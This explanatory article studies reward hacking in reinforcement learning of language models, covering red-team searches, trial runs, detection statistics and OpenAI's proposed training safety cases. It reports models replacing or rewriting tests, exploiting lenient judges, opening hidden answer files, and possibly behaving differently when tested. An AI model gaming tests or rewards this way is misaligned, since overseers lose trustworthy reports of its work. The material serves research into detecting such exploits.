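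A language model judged whether a plan matched a known loophole, and it agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. But a vague or wide-ranging plan can match many loopholes. A one-paragraph plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of the ten on record. The measure also covers only loopholes that regulators or researchers already knew about, so it can't show how many remain undiscovered.

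How designers phrase the request affects whether a model refuses. The model often refused when Liu, Mou and colleagues told it outright to hack the system, but almost never when they asked it to score as many points as possible, even though its plans exploited the rules. A designer can't tell from a refusal whether the reward has loopholes.

The model also found exploits more easily than it recognised them. When the researchers asked it to judge the loopholes it had found through training, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative. It did well on plans with obvious legal or ethical problems and badly on plans that used vague procedures or the interaction of several rules. This is a reason to judge attacks with a held-out measure or a separate reviewer, and to exclude the attacker's own account of its plan.

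To test whether heavier penalties would help, Liu, Mou and colleagues also multiplied every penalty by factors from 0 to 20 and left the gains unchanged. With larger penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but it eventually found roughly the same share of the known loopholes.

The training reward weakens this result as support for Verma's claim that changing the weights only moves the exploit. The reward depended on whether a plan obeyed the rules, whether it beat the best score so far and how it ranked among the six plans in its group, so the best valid plan in a group earned reward however many points it had lost. In an ordinary weighted sum, a large enough penalty can make an exploit score worse than honest behaviour, but this experiment did not test that.

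The model also kept finding loopholes when each exploit was banned after its discovery. In five environments that ran for 100 rounds instead of 10, it was still finding them at the end. Many of the new rules banned the wording of an exploit but not its mechanism.

### Which exploit will training find first?

After a search finds several exploits, designers must decide which to fix first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the exploit the verifier accepts most often can be the wrong choice, because training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it.

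They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, using a language model judge as the only reward. Some judges accept empty answers, such as a single symbol or an opening phrase with nothing after it. For each such pattern, Lyu and colleagues calculated its exposure before training:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2 percent of them and fools the judge 60 percent of the time is rewarded about 3 times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5 percent and fools the judge 90 percent of the time is rewarded about once.

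The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. For six further runs, the team chose pairs of patterns in which one had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher false-positive rate or the higher frequency. In all six, the policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first.

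All of these exploits appeared on hard problems. When most answers to a question are wrong, an accepted exploit scores far above its group's average, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. On easy problems, correct answers also earn the reward, so an exploit has little advantage.

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers showed any of the patterns, so Lyu and colleagues added the patterns to the model's training examples before reinforcement learning began. Without this step, the policy did not exploit its judge within 300 training steps. A red team may therefore find exploits that a particular policy would rarely discover, at least in a short run.

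A rarer exploit still isn't safe to leave unfixed, because exposure predicts only which exploit spreads first. In three of the four runs where the first exploit to spread had the lower false-positive rate, the other one overtook it before the end of training. Once most answers in a group use the same exploit, it no longer scores much above the group's average, and a rarer exploit that fools the judge more reliably starts to spread.

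## What does a trial training run reveal?

The attackers in those studies made a limited number of attempts at each task. Reinforcement learning makes tens of thousands of attempts and adjusts the policy after every batch, so training also searches for exploits. A trial run, which is a short version of the planned training, shows what this search finds while mistakes are still easy to fix.

A model can learn to exploit a loophole without any intent to cheat. If a few answers in ten thousand happen to use one and score above the other answers to the same question, GRPO makes similar answers more likely, and the next batch contains more of them.

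### A coding model that replaced its tests

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) followed this process from start to finish. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 992 programming problems. The reward had two terms, 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for the right code format. The loophole was that the model's code could redefine the function that ran the tests. The prompt named the function but did not say that the model could replace it. A researcher could easily create the same flaw by loading the tests and then running the model's code in the same program.

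Wong and colleagues counted an answer as a hack if it passed only the model's own version of the tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to in 0.09 percent of its answers, or about one answer every four steps at 256 answers per step. In every run without a countermeasure, hacking became dominant within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model hacked on 79 percent of held-out problems. On another 14 percent, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. A copy trained with the loophole closed hacked about 0 percent of the time.

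Such a rare behaviour could spread because of how GRPO normalises scores. Suppose 15 of the 16 answers to a problem fail the tests and score 0.5 each, while the other replaces the tests and scores 3.5. After normalisation, the exploit gets +3.9 and each failure gets −0.3. Only about a fifth of the untrained model's answers to the training problems were correct, so on harder problems a group could easily contain no correct answer to compete with the exploit.

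The team then tried two ways of handling answers that a detector flagged as hacks. One subtracted 3 points, the same amount awarded for correctness, and the other removed the answers from the training update. They ran each combination three times.

| Detector | Accuracy during training | Penalty | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original tests | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| A probe that reads the model's internal activity | About 80% (penalty runs) | 0% hacking | One of three runs hacked |
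| A language model judge | About 50% | Hacking stayed low, coding suffered | Two of three runs hacked, coding suffered |

The judge worked for assigning penalties despite its poor accuracy because it caught 85 to 95 percent of the hacks. Most of its errors were false alarms, which penalized legitimate code and slowed learning. Another method, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the exploit to the training prompts and removes it afterwards, so that the model may learn to exploit only when asked. Its results varied widely between runs.

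One failed run shows how to size a penalty. Its simulated detector was 90 percent accurate, so a hack earned 0.5 points nine times in ten and 3.5 points otherwise:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An ordinary wrong answer earned 0.5, so the reward still favoured hacking. As in the delivery example, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the detection rate. Here that is 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3, but the penalty was only 3. Wong and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.1, although it would also have punished honest answers more heavily when the detector wrongly flagged them.

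A trial can also show whether a detector stays accurate during training. In the runs where the model hacked its reward, detector accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps. In one of them, the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. There were too few of these runs to establish that the model had learned to evade its detectors.

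### What a useful trial records

Logging each term separately would not have exposed the coding exploit, because the correctness term rose along with the total. Wong and colleagues saw the exploit because they also ran the original tests where the model's code couldn't change them, as a held-out measure.

Logging each reward term separately would help with the search assistant. If it switched to the shortcut, the total reward would barely change, but the correctness term would fall from 0.40 to 0.10. Designers could also track the share of reward that comes from wrong answers, which is about 9 percent for the careful strategy and 72 percent for the shortcut.

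After his search agent's reward and accuracy diverged, Verma built a log that records, for each answer, the score on each reward term, the searches, whether the retrieved text supports the answer, and the type of failure. He believes, in hindsight, that the log would have caught the hacking. It also helps to distinguish gaming the reward from being unable to do the task. On a benchmark about obscure people and places, it showed that many wrong answers came from a search tool that did not return the relevant facts.

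As a control, Wong and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems with the loophole closed. This let them attribute the extra hacking to the loophole and check whether each countermeasure had harmed the model's coding.

Repeated runs matter because most runs with a countermeasure either stayed free of hacking or reached a hacking rate of 40 to 60 percent. With the 90 percent detector and a penalty, the model hacked in one run in three, so a designer who ran a single trial might well have seen nothing wrong.

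Before the run starts, designers should also write down the conditions for stopping it, because a rising reward is easy to mistake for progress. For the search assistant, they might stop if accuracy on 500 held-out questions is more than 7 points below its best value for two checks in a row, if the average number of searches falls below two, or if more than a third of the reward comes from wrong answers.

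### The same loophole with different starting policies

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a similar environment to find out where hacking comes from. The model must use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. It receives two files, one with the problem and one with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can earn the reward by finding a correct expression or by changing the problem or the test.

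The training reward combines the test result with a small format term. The true reward, which training never uses, checks the expression against the original numbers and target. An answer is a hack if it passes the test but fails the original problem, so the hacking rate is exact.

Of eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only two learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The other six improved at the actual task. Khalifa and colleagues then trained those six on worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which is a common preparation step. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2 percent of the 15,599 solutions, or roughly 190, were hacks because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer.

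After this preparation, the models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80 to 90 percent, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

The proportion of hacks among the example solutions seems to matter more than their number. When the team prepared Llama 3.2 3B with only 2,000 solutions, 100 of them hacks, its hacking rate later reached about 80 percent. The earlier set contained almost twice as many hacks, but mixed with far more honest solutions.

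The starting policy also affected which exploit appeared. Qwen2.5-3B, which hacked without preparation, changed the target number to one it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test.

Removing the hacks from the worked solutions held hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning and gave the highest true score of any remedy, about 0.78. Strict instructions not to touch the test also suppressed hacking, but the strictest version reduced the true score to zero.

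*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reuses the environment with a much higher share of hacks in the demonstrations, 10 percent. Training on the test reward alone again led quickly to hacking. Adding a reward learned from the demonstrations kept hacking minimal, and accuracy nearly matched that of a control trained on the true reward. The researchers caution that this method will not always prevent hacking.

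These results limit what a designer can conclude from a trial that starts with a convenient substitute model. Six models would have passed a trial with this reward, but at least two of them would have failed badly after a routine preparation step. Khalifa and colleagues' environment covers only open cheating within a single answer, so it can't show how starting policies affect subtler exploits or a poor trade-off between terms.

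### When a stronger learner finds more

A trial often uses a smaller model than the real run, which can hide problems. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments: traffic, a pandemic, insulin doses and an Atari game. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

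In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at some network size. In the traffic simulation, where the reward was average speed, small networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway with little disturbance. Networks above a certain size instead held the car on the ramp, an exploit that Laidlaw and colleagues also describe, and the average journey became much longer.

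A designer who had tested only the small networks would have seen a reward that worked and could not have predicted the drop from the trend. Pan and colleagues found the same problem with other kinds of capability. When traffic agents could control their acceleration more finely, the reward they trained on stayed about the same while the true reward fell. In the Atari game, a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement helped at first but hurt as training went on.

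The paper's list of harmful cases includes only one of the four rewards with wrong weights, but four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured it in too narrow an area. The list omits the Atari reward, which also had wrong weights, even though longer training on it lowered the true reward. The count therefore understates how often wrong weights can do harm.

Later results suggest that more capable models don't always hack more. In the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone made Qwen2.5-3B hack but not the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Among the image models that Yao and colleagues trained, the smallest hacked more than the largest. A stronger model may find an exploit that a weaker one can't carry out, but it may also solve more tasks as intended and so have less to gain from exploits. Designers therefore can't assume that the amount of hacking in a small model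 is either an upper or a lower limit on the amount in the full run.

### Weights that suit only one learner

Designers often adjust the weights after a trial run, then run another. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues compared thousands of reward functions in a small grid where an agent must drink before it can eat. Each function gave one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true measure of performance was the time the agent spent not hungry. Across different learning rates, discount factors and algorithms, a function's rank in one set-up did little to predict its rank in another, and some functions that worked well in one set-up did badly in another.

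Thirty experts then chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for the same task. Sixty-eight percent wrote overfit rewards, which suited their chosen algorithm and settings at the expense of others. Even in this simple grid, 53 percent wrote rewards whose best policy was not the behaviour they intended.

Booth and colleagues trace much of the second problem to experts scoring each situation by how good it seems, while the algorithm adds the scores up over time. An expert might give a few points for being hungry but not thirsty, since that is better than being hungry and thirsty. If that score is high enough, the agent earns the most by staying at the water for the whole episode.

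Weights tuned in trials with a small model may therefore need retuning for the real one. Designers who reuse someone else's weights face the same problem and often lack the details they need. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end a journey and the length of a time step.

Repeated tuning against a held-out measure also makes that measure less reliable. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward, trains a policy, looks at the results and revises the reward. Most of these rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. Many of the methods choose between rewards by benchmark score, so the benchmark can itself be gamed.

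Two of the researchers watched the resulting policies, which were trained on simulated walking and crawling tasks. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies, which hopped backwards or rocked in place, scored about as well. The study is small, with only two raters, both authors, but the scripted policies show without relying on those ratings that the benchmark gives high rewards for behaviour nobody would call walking. Designers who choose weights by one held-out measure should keep a second measure that plays no part in the choice, such as having people read a sample of answers.

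### How many questions a held-out measure needs

A small held-out test can miss a real loss or show a false gain. In early tests with about 36 questions per benchmark, the best copy of Verma's search agent scored 66.7 percent on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but the same copy scored 55.6 percent on 500 questions.

For a score p on n questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

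1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 66.7 percent on 36 questions has a 95 percent margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.667 × 0.333 / 36), or about 15 points, which gives a range of 51 to 82 percent. A score of 55.6 percent on 500 questions has a margin of about 4 points and a range of 51 to 60 percent. The two results are compatible, although the first is 11 points higher.

| Questions | Margin of error at a score of 50% |
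|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

Picking the best of several scores makes the error worse, because the highest score probably owes something to luck. If ten copies all had a true score of 55.6 percent and each was tested on a different set of 36 questions, the highest of the ten scores would average about 68 percent. Verma's 66.7 percent was also the highest of several scores. Copies tested on the same questions share some of the luck, so the effect was probably smaller in his case.

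Comparing two copies takes more questions than scoring one. Verma writes that a test with 500 questions can detect a gap of 5 points. But if each copy gets a separate set of 500 questions, the margin on the difference is about 6 points (√2 times the 4.4-point margin on a single score), and reducing it to 5 takes roughly 770 questions each. Giving both copies the same questions usually helps, since the designer can then count only the questions on which they differ. These margins don't include the variation between training runs, which more questions can't reduce.

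Testing the search assistant on 100 questions would be more than enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 40 percent to 10, but probably not a drop from 40 percent to 36. Even with the smaller drop, the total reward would increase if the other terms together rose by more than 0.04.

### What a clean trial licenses

A trial run that reveals no exploit shows only that this policy, trained from this starting point with this reward for this many steps, did not find one that the held-out measure could detect. Designers may still reasonably begin the full run, because a common exploit that earns a high reward would probably have appeared.

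A short trial run can miss exploits that would appear in a longer one. Wong and colleagues' runs drew 51,200 answers each. If the starting policy produced some exploit once in a million answers, a run of that size would have about a 5 percent chance of producing it at all, while a run a hundred times longer would almost certainly produce it several times. Exploits can also take time to spread. In the runs with planted biases described earlier, exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so a 200-step trial could have ended too soon. The repaired reward for insulin doses passed a shorter run but failed a longer one.

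Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes in behavior as models got larger, so several clean trials at smaller sizes don't justify assuming that a larger model will also be clean. If the budget allows only one trial, a short one with the full-size model, given the same preparation as in the real run, is a better test than a long one with a small model. The short trial still can't reveal exploits that take longer to learn.

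The full run should therefore keep the logs, held-out measures and stopping rules, with checks frequent enough to catch a rapid change. In the coding environment, hacking went from almost absent to the most common way of earning the reward in about 100 steps, so a designer who checked every 200 steps would not have noticed until training ended.

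## What does it show when no exploit is found?

Verifier tests, red-teaming and trial training runs can all end without anyone finding an exploit. A sound reward would produce that result, but several faults in the search would produce it too.

| Why a search finds nothing | How it could happen with the search assistant | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The attempts never reached the verifier's rules | The citation verifier can't parse the test answers, so it rejects them all | Run correct answers too, and check that it accepts them |
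| The searcher lacked the skill | A small model never thinks of stopping after one search | Plant loopholes of varying difficulty and count how many it finds |
| The searcher declined to cheat | A model refuses to write answers it considers misleading | Point it to a planted loophole and see whether it uses it |
| The search looked where training will not go | Attackers try to alter the search log, while the policy drifts towards fewer searches | Compare the attempts with samples from the policy during a trial run |
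| There was nothing to find | No policy within reach earns more reward by getting fewer answers right | Nothing shows this directly |

In the jsonschema result that Ray reported, no wrong tool calls were accepted because the program could parse none of them, so those attempts never reached the rules.

A search can also succeed without anyone noticing, because a reviewer without a held-out measure might record the one-search shortcut as an improvement.

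### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose a searcher has the same unknown chance p of finding an exploit on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set that chance to 5 percent and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n × p is about 3.

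| Failed attempts | Exact upper limit on p | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 15 | 18% | 20% |
| 49 | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

This is a 95 percent confidence limit. If the true rate were above it, n failures in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what the designers had reason to believe before the search.

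This formula gives the earlier limit of about 6 percent for the 49 attempts made without the verifier's code. Zhong and colleagues' attack-and-repair loop stops after three failures in a row, when the attacker's success rate could still be as high as 63 percent.

Real searches often break the assumptions behind the limit. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues tested the final verifier with 133 attacks, and all failed. If the attacks were independent, the limit would be 2.2 percent. But they came from only 15 published exploits, with about nine attempts at each. If attempts at the same exploit tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 15 independent trials, and the limit rises to 18 percent.

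The chance of success also varies from task to task. Unaided attacks on the repaired Terminal Bench verifiers succeeded 16.7 percent of the time, with three attempts per task. If every task had been equally easy to exploit, attackers would have beaten about 42 percent of them at least once, but they beat 30.3 percent. An average over many tasks can therefore hide a few that attackers beat almost every time.

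The limit also applies only to the searcher that made the attempts. A different searcher may have a much higher success rate against the same reward.

### Testing volume and training volume

Even a careful test can miss an exploit that the policy could go on to produce repeatedly in training. Suppose the exploit appears, on average, in one of every 100,000 of the policy's ordinary answers. The chance of seeing it in 300 test samples is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰, or about 0.3 percent. In a training run with a million samples, it would appear ten times on average, and the chance that it never appears is about 1 in 22,000.

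To be 95 percent confident that an exploit would appear less than once on average in a training run of N samples, a designer would need about 3N test samples without seeing it. Ordinary sampling is impractical for this because the test would be about three times as large as the training run.

An exploit that appears in training may not spread. The exploit in this example appears ten times in a million, which might be too rare for training to reinforce it. By comparison, the coding model that learned to replace its tests began by hacking or attempting to hack in 0.09 percent of its answers, about 90 times as often. But the policy changes during training, and an unrelated change could make the exploit more common.

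Deliberate attacks can make up for some of the difference in volume. If telling a model to look for exploits raised the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, then 300 attempts would find the exploit about 95 percent of the time. The value of red-teaming depends heavily on the size of this increase, which varies between exploits. An instruction to cheat would greatly increase attempts to tamper with a test file, but it might barely raise the rate of an exploit that the policy reaches through many small changes, such as gradually longer answers.

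The length of each test matters as well as the number of tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed in new ways when staff used it. The company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed all of these failures, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from them. It attributes part of the problem to persistence, since a model that keeps working has more opportunities to take an unwanted action. These were failures in use rather than exploits of a known reward, but a short test of a long task could miss exploits for the same reason.

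### Forecasting behaviour that is too rare to see

Counting successes ignores information, because a model assigns some probability to an exploit even when its answer doesn't contain one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used those probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict what a much larger sample would contain.

They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. For a specific piece of text, the model's own token probabilities give this number directly, so a chance of one in a million can be measured without sampling a million answers. The method then has three steps:

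1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of n, where a prompt in the top 1/n of the sample is the riskiest one expected among n prompts.
3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size, and the line implies the same proportional shrinkage for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

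Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50, partly because each line was fitted to only ten points.

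A reward designer could use the same approach for a known exploit, such as a stock answer that fools the judge. The designer could measure how likely the starting policy is to write that answer on each of 1,000 training prompts, then forecast the probability for the most vulnerable prompt among 100,000. Jones and colleagues did not test reward hacking, and two of their assumptions limit this use. The behaviour must be defined in advance, so the designer can't use the forecast to find an exploit that nobody has thought of. The test prompts and the model must also match those in deployment, but training changes the model after every batch, so the forecast would be most reliable for the first few steps.

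### From an empty search to a probability

A designer who wants to know how likely it is that a loophole remains needs two more numbers. One is the prior, π, the probability of a loophole before the search. The other is the search's detection power, d, the probability that it finds a loophole that exists. After an empty search, Bayes' rule gives

P(loophole) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

If 80 of 100 reward designs have a loophole, a search with a detection power of 0.5 finds it in 40 of them. The search finds nothing in the other 40 or in the 20 sound designs, so 40 of the 60 designs with no exploit found, or 67 percent, still have a loophole. With a power of 0.9, the search misses only 8 flawed designs, so the share falls to 8 of 28, or 29 percent.

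| Detection power | Chance of a loophole after an empty search, prior 0.8 | The same, prior 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The prior depends on what counts as a loophole. Under the strict definition that Skalse and colleagues used, almost every weighted sum has one, so the prior is close to 1 and the formula gives a result close to 1 after almost any search. A useful question has to be narrower, for example whether the reward has a loophole that this policy could find during this run and that would lower accuracy by more than 5 points. The audits of pass/fail tasks found exploits in 16 to 22 percent of them, which gives a rough prior for verifiers of that type, but no comparable audit covers the weights in a sum.

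### Planting loopholes to measure detection power

Designers can estimate how well a search detects loopholes by planting known flaws in copies of the reward and counting how many the search finds. For the search assistant, one copy might award citation points again each time a citation is repeated, and another might raise the search penalty to 0.2. The searchers should also receive some unaltered copies, without being told which are which. Otherwise, they may keep looking only because they know there is a flaw to find.

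A small number of planted flaws gives only a rough estimate of a search's power. If a search finds 18 of 20, its estimated power is 0.9, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.99. With a prior probability of 0.8 that a loophole exists, the chance that one remains after an empty search then ranges from 5 to 56 percent. If the search finds all 20, applying the rule of three to the missed flaws puts its power above roughly 0.86.

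These estimates apply to loopholes like the planted ones, which may be easier to find than real ones. People plant flaws that they can imagine, and an attacker can often imagine them too. Planted flaws also tend to sit in one place, such as a missing check, whereas the one-search shortcut comes from the combined effect of several reasonable terms. Any real loophole left after a careful review is also one that the reviewers missed.

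In the simulated regulations that Liu, Mou and colleagues built, the searches did not clearly find planted loopholes more often than known real ones. But regulators had already discovered the real loopholes, so they are easier to find than loopholes nobody has noticed.

A designer can make the test more realistic by taking a loophole that earlier red-teaming missed and a trial run exposed, and putting it back into a copy of the reward for a new searcher to find. Such a loophole has already proved hard to find. The designer can also estimate detection power separately for verifier errors and for bad trade-off rates, since a search that is good at finding one may be poor at finding the other.

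### A searcher that can cheat but doesn't

A test's chance of finding a loophole depends on the model's skill and on its willingness to exploit the loophole. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in a set of text games and gave language models a simulated file system alongside each game. They did not ask the models to cheat, and a program recorded each time a model used a planted exploit, such as by opening a hidden file that contained the answer.

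In one experiment, models played Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word, and the researchers made the answer file progressively harder to reach. At the easiest level, the instructions stated where the file was. At the next level, the model had to list the files in its folder to notice it. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, opened the file in all 30 runs at the easiest level and in none at any harder level.

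A test that began at the second level would have recorded zero for both models. A designer might have concluded that the models were honest or that the game had no flaw, when in fact the models used the answer every time they knew where it was and had not looked for it otherwise. Alternatively, the models may have taken the stated location as permission to open the file, in which case the easiest level measures something closer to obedience than willingness to cheat.

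Results for one type of exploit did not carry over to another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution, but it used a planted bug in the game's code in 28 percent of its runs. Roth and colleagues ran each model five times on each of 11 games with hidden solutions, so the true rate of opening them could still be up to about 5 percent after 55 runs without a case, even if the runs were independent.

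How often models cheated also depended on the test conditions. Models generally cheated more as the games became harder, so a search on easy tasks can miss exploits that appear when honest success is difficult. Instructions that explicitly banned exploits reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. When models kept their memory across ten games, they often played several before first using an exploit, and a model that had cheated once almost always did so again.

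A red team looking for loopholes should therefore give its model hard tasks, a memory of earlier attempts and explicit permission to exploit the reward. The memory may help the model find loopholes, but it makes the attempts depend on one another, which weakens the 3/n limit. Before trusting an empty result, the team can plant a loophole and show the model where it is. If the model still doesn't use it, the team has learned little about the reward from the search.

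How often a model cheats under ordinary instructions indicates what the starting policy is likely to do early in training, which is a different question from whether an exploit exists. A separate red-team model's refusal doesn't show what the policy will do, because a policy can learn an exploit without intending to.

Roth and colleagues point out that their automatic record can't show intent either, since a model may open a file out of curiosity. Their method also assumes that the original games have no flaws.

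### Testing again after a repair

Suppose a reward has ten loopholes and a searcher can find six of them. Designers repair those six and have the same searcher try again. It finds nothing, because the remaining four are the ones it can't find. Its detection power was 0.6 before the repairs and is zero afterwards. A designer who put 0.6 into Bayes' formula with a prior of 0.8 would calculate a 62 percent chance that a loophole remains, although four certainly do.

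Something similar happened in the KernelBench run where the attacker had neither the verifier's code nor shared fixes. After the attacker gave up, Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded in 20 percent of its unaided attempts.

Retesting with the same searcher is still useful for checking that a repair works and has not opened a new loophole that the searcher can find. But only attempts against the final version count toward n in the 3/n limit. If 200 attempts fail against earlier versions and three fail against the final one, n is 3.

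To get evidence about the remaining loopholes, designers need a searcher that played no part in the repairs, preferably a model from another developer or a person who has not seen the earlier attacks. If this searcher finds a loophole and the designers fix it, the next test needs a new searcher. Tests with planted loopholes need one too, because a searcher that has already seen them may recognise them.

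### When an empty search is good evidence

Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker's limits matter less if the attacker and the policy come from the same generation of models. Such models have similar training data and abilities, so they tend to find the same exploits, and the policy would probably miss any exploit that the attacker misses. By this argument, designers only need to find the loopholes within the policy's reach.

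Their Terminal Bench results are consistent with this, because the repairs blocked a larger share of the unaided attacks than of the exploits people had devised. Zhong and colleagues consider the unaided attacks closer to what happens in reinforcement learning.

The argument that similar models share blind spots is strongest for exploits that come from a single clever idea and weakest for those that training reaches gradually. If a policy earns slightly more reward for each search it skips, it can learn to skip too many without any model having planned it. Training also produces far more attempts than a typical red team, and the policy may become more capable during the run than the attacker was. The argument is plausible but has not been tested directly, because Zhong and colleagues did not train a policy against their repaired verifiers.

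A strong search that finds nothing should still change a designer's mind. Suppose the searcher is at least as capable as the policy, can read the verifier's code, is allowed to cheat, and has found 95 percent of a varied set of planted loopholes. If it finds nothing in the final version, the probability that a loophole exists falls from a prior of 0.8 to about 0.17. A designer who rejected that evidence because some loophole might still exist would have to reject nearly every reward, since almost none are free of loopholes under the strict definition.

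Other evidence can reduce some of the risk that remains when a search finds no exploit. If the verifier catches every breach, a penalty larger than the greatest possible gain from a breach removes the incentive to commit one. The guarantees for policies that stay close to a known one limit the loss as long as their assumptions hold.

### What OpenAI asks for before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, and the aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI models as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear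 power.

Several of OpenAI's training safety guidelines address the weaknesses of a search that finds no exploit. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's post, describes a "dissent report" in which another member of the team looks for gaps in the safety case and gives an independent view of the risk. Each senior reviewer can then veto the training run. The developers must also have a plan for pausing training if a later discovery undermines the safety case.

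The Indian Express (2026) reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI recommends using agents and people to review training data, and tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their environment. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, which would make a failure to find exploits less informative.

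OpenAI also recommends attacking its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models train, with checkpoints from the training run itself. These checkpoints match the policy being trained more closely than any other model could. OpenAI proposes this method for testing containment, but a designer could use it to test rewards by pausing a run, telling a copy of the current policy to exploit the reward, and repeating the search as the policy improves. The copy should be separate from the training run so that the instructions to cheat don't influence the policy.

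OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may prevent or limit the harm. For a reward with several terms, those layers could be the held-out measures, logs and stopping rules from the trial run, which would still operate if the search had missed an exploit.

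### What each result supports

| Test result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The verifier accepted no wrong answers but could not parse any of them | None about its rules |
| The searcher did not use a planted loophole after being shown where it was | None about the reward, because this searcher can't test it |
| Ordinary sampling produced no exploit in 300 answers | This policy, before further training, probably produces a recognisable exploit in fewer than 1 percent of answers to such questions |
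| All 49 independent attacks on the final version failed | This searcher's success rate per attack is probably below 5.9 percent |
| All stored attacks failed after a repair | The repair blocks those attacks |
| The searcher used in the repairs found nothing more | That searcher no longer succeeds easily |
| A new searcher found 18 of 20 planted loopholes and no others | Real loopholes similar to the planted ones are less likely than before. With a prior of 0.8 and a power of 0.9, the chance that one remains is about 29 percent |
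| A new searcher at least as capable as the policy, with the code and permission to cheat, found nearly all the planted loopholes and no others | An exploit that such a searcher could easily think of is unlikely, but one that training reaches gradually could remain |
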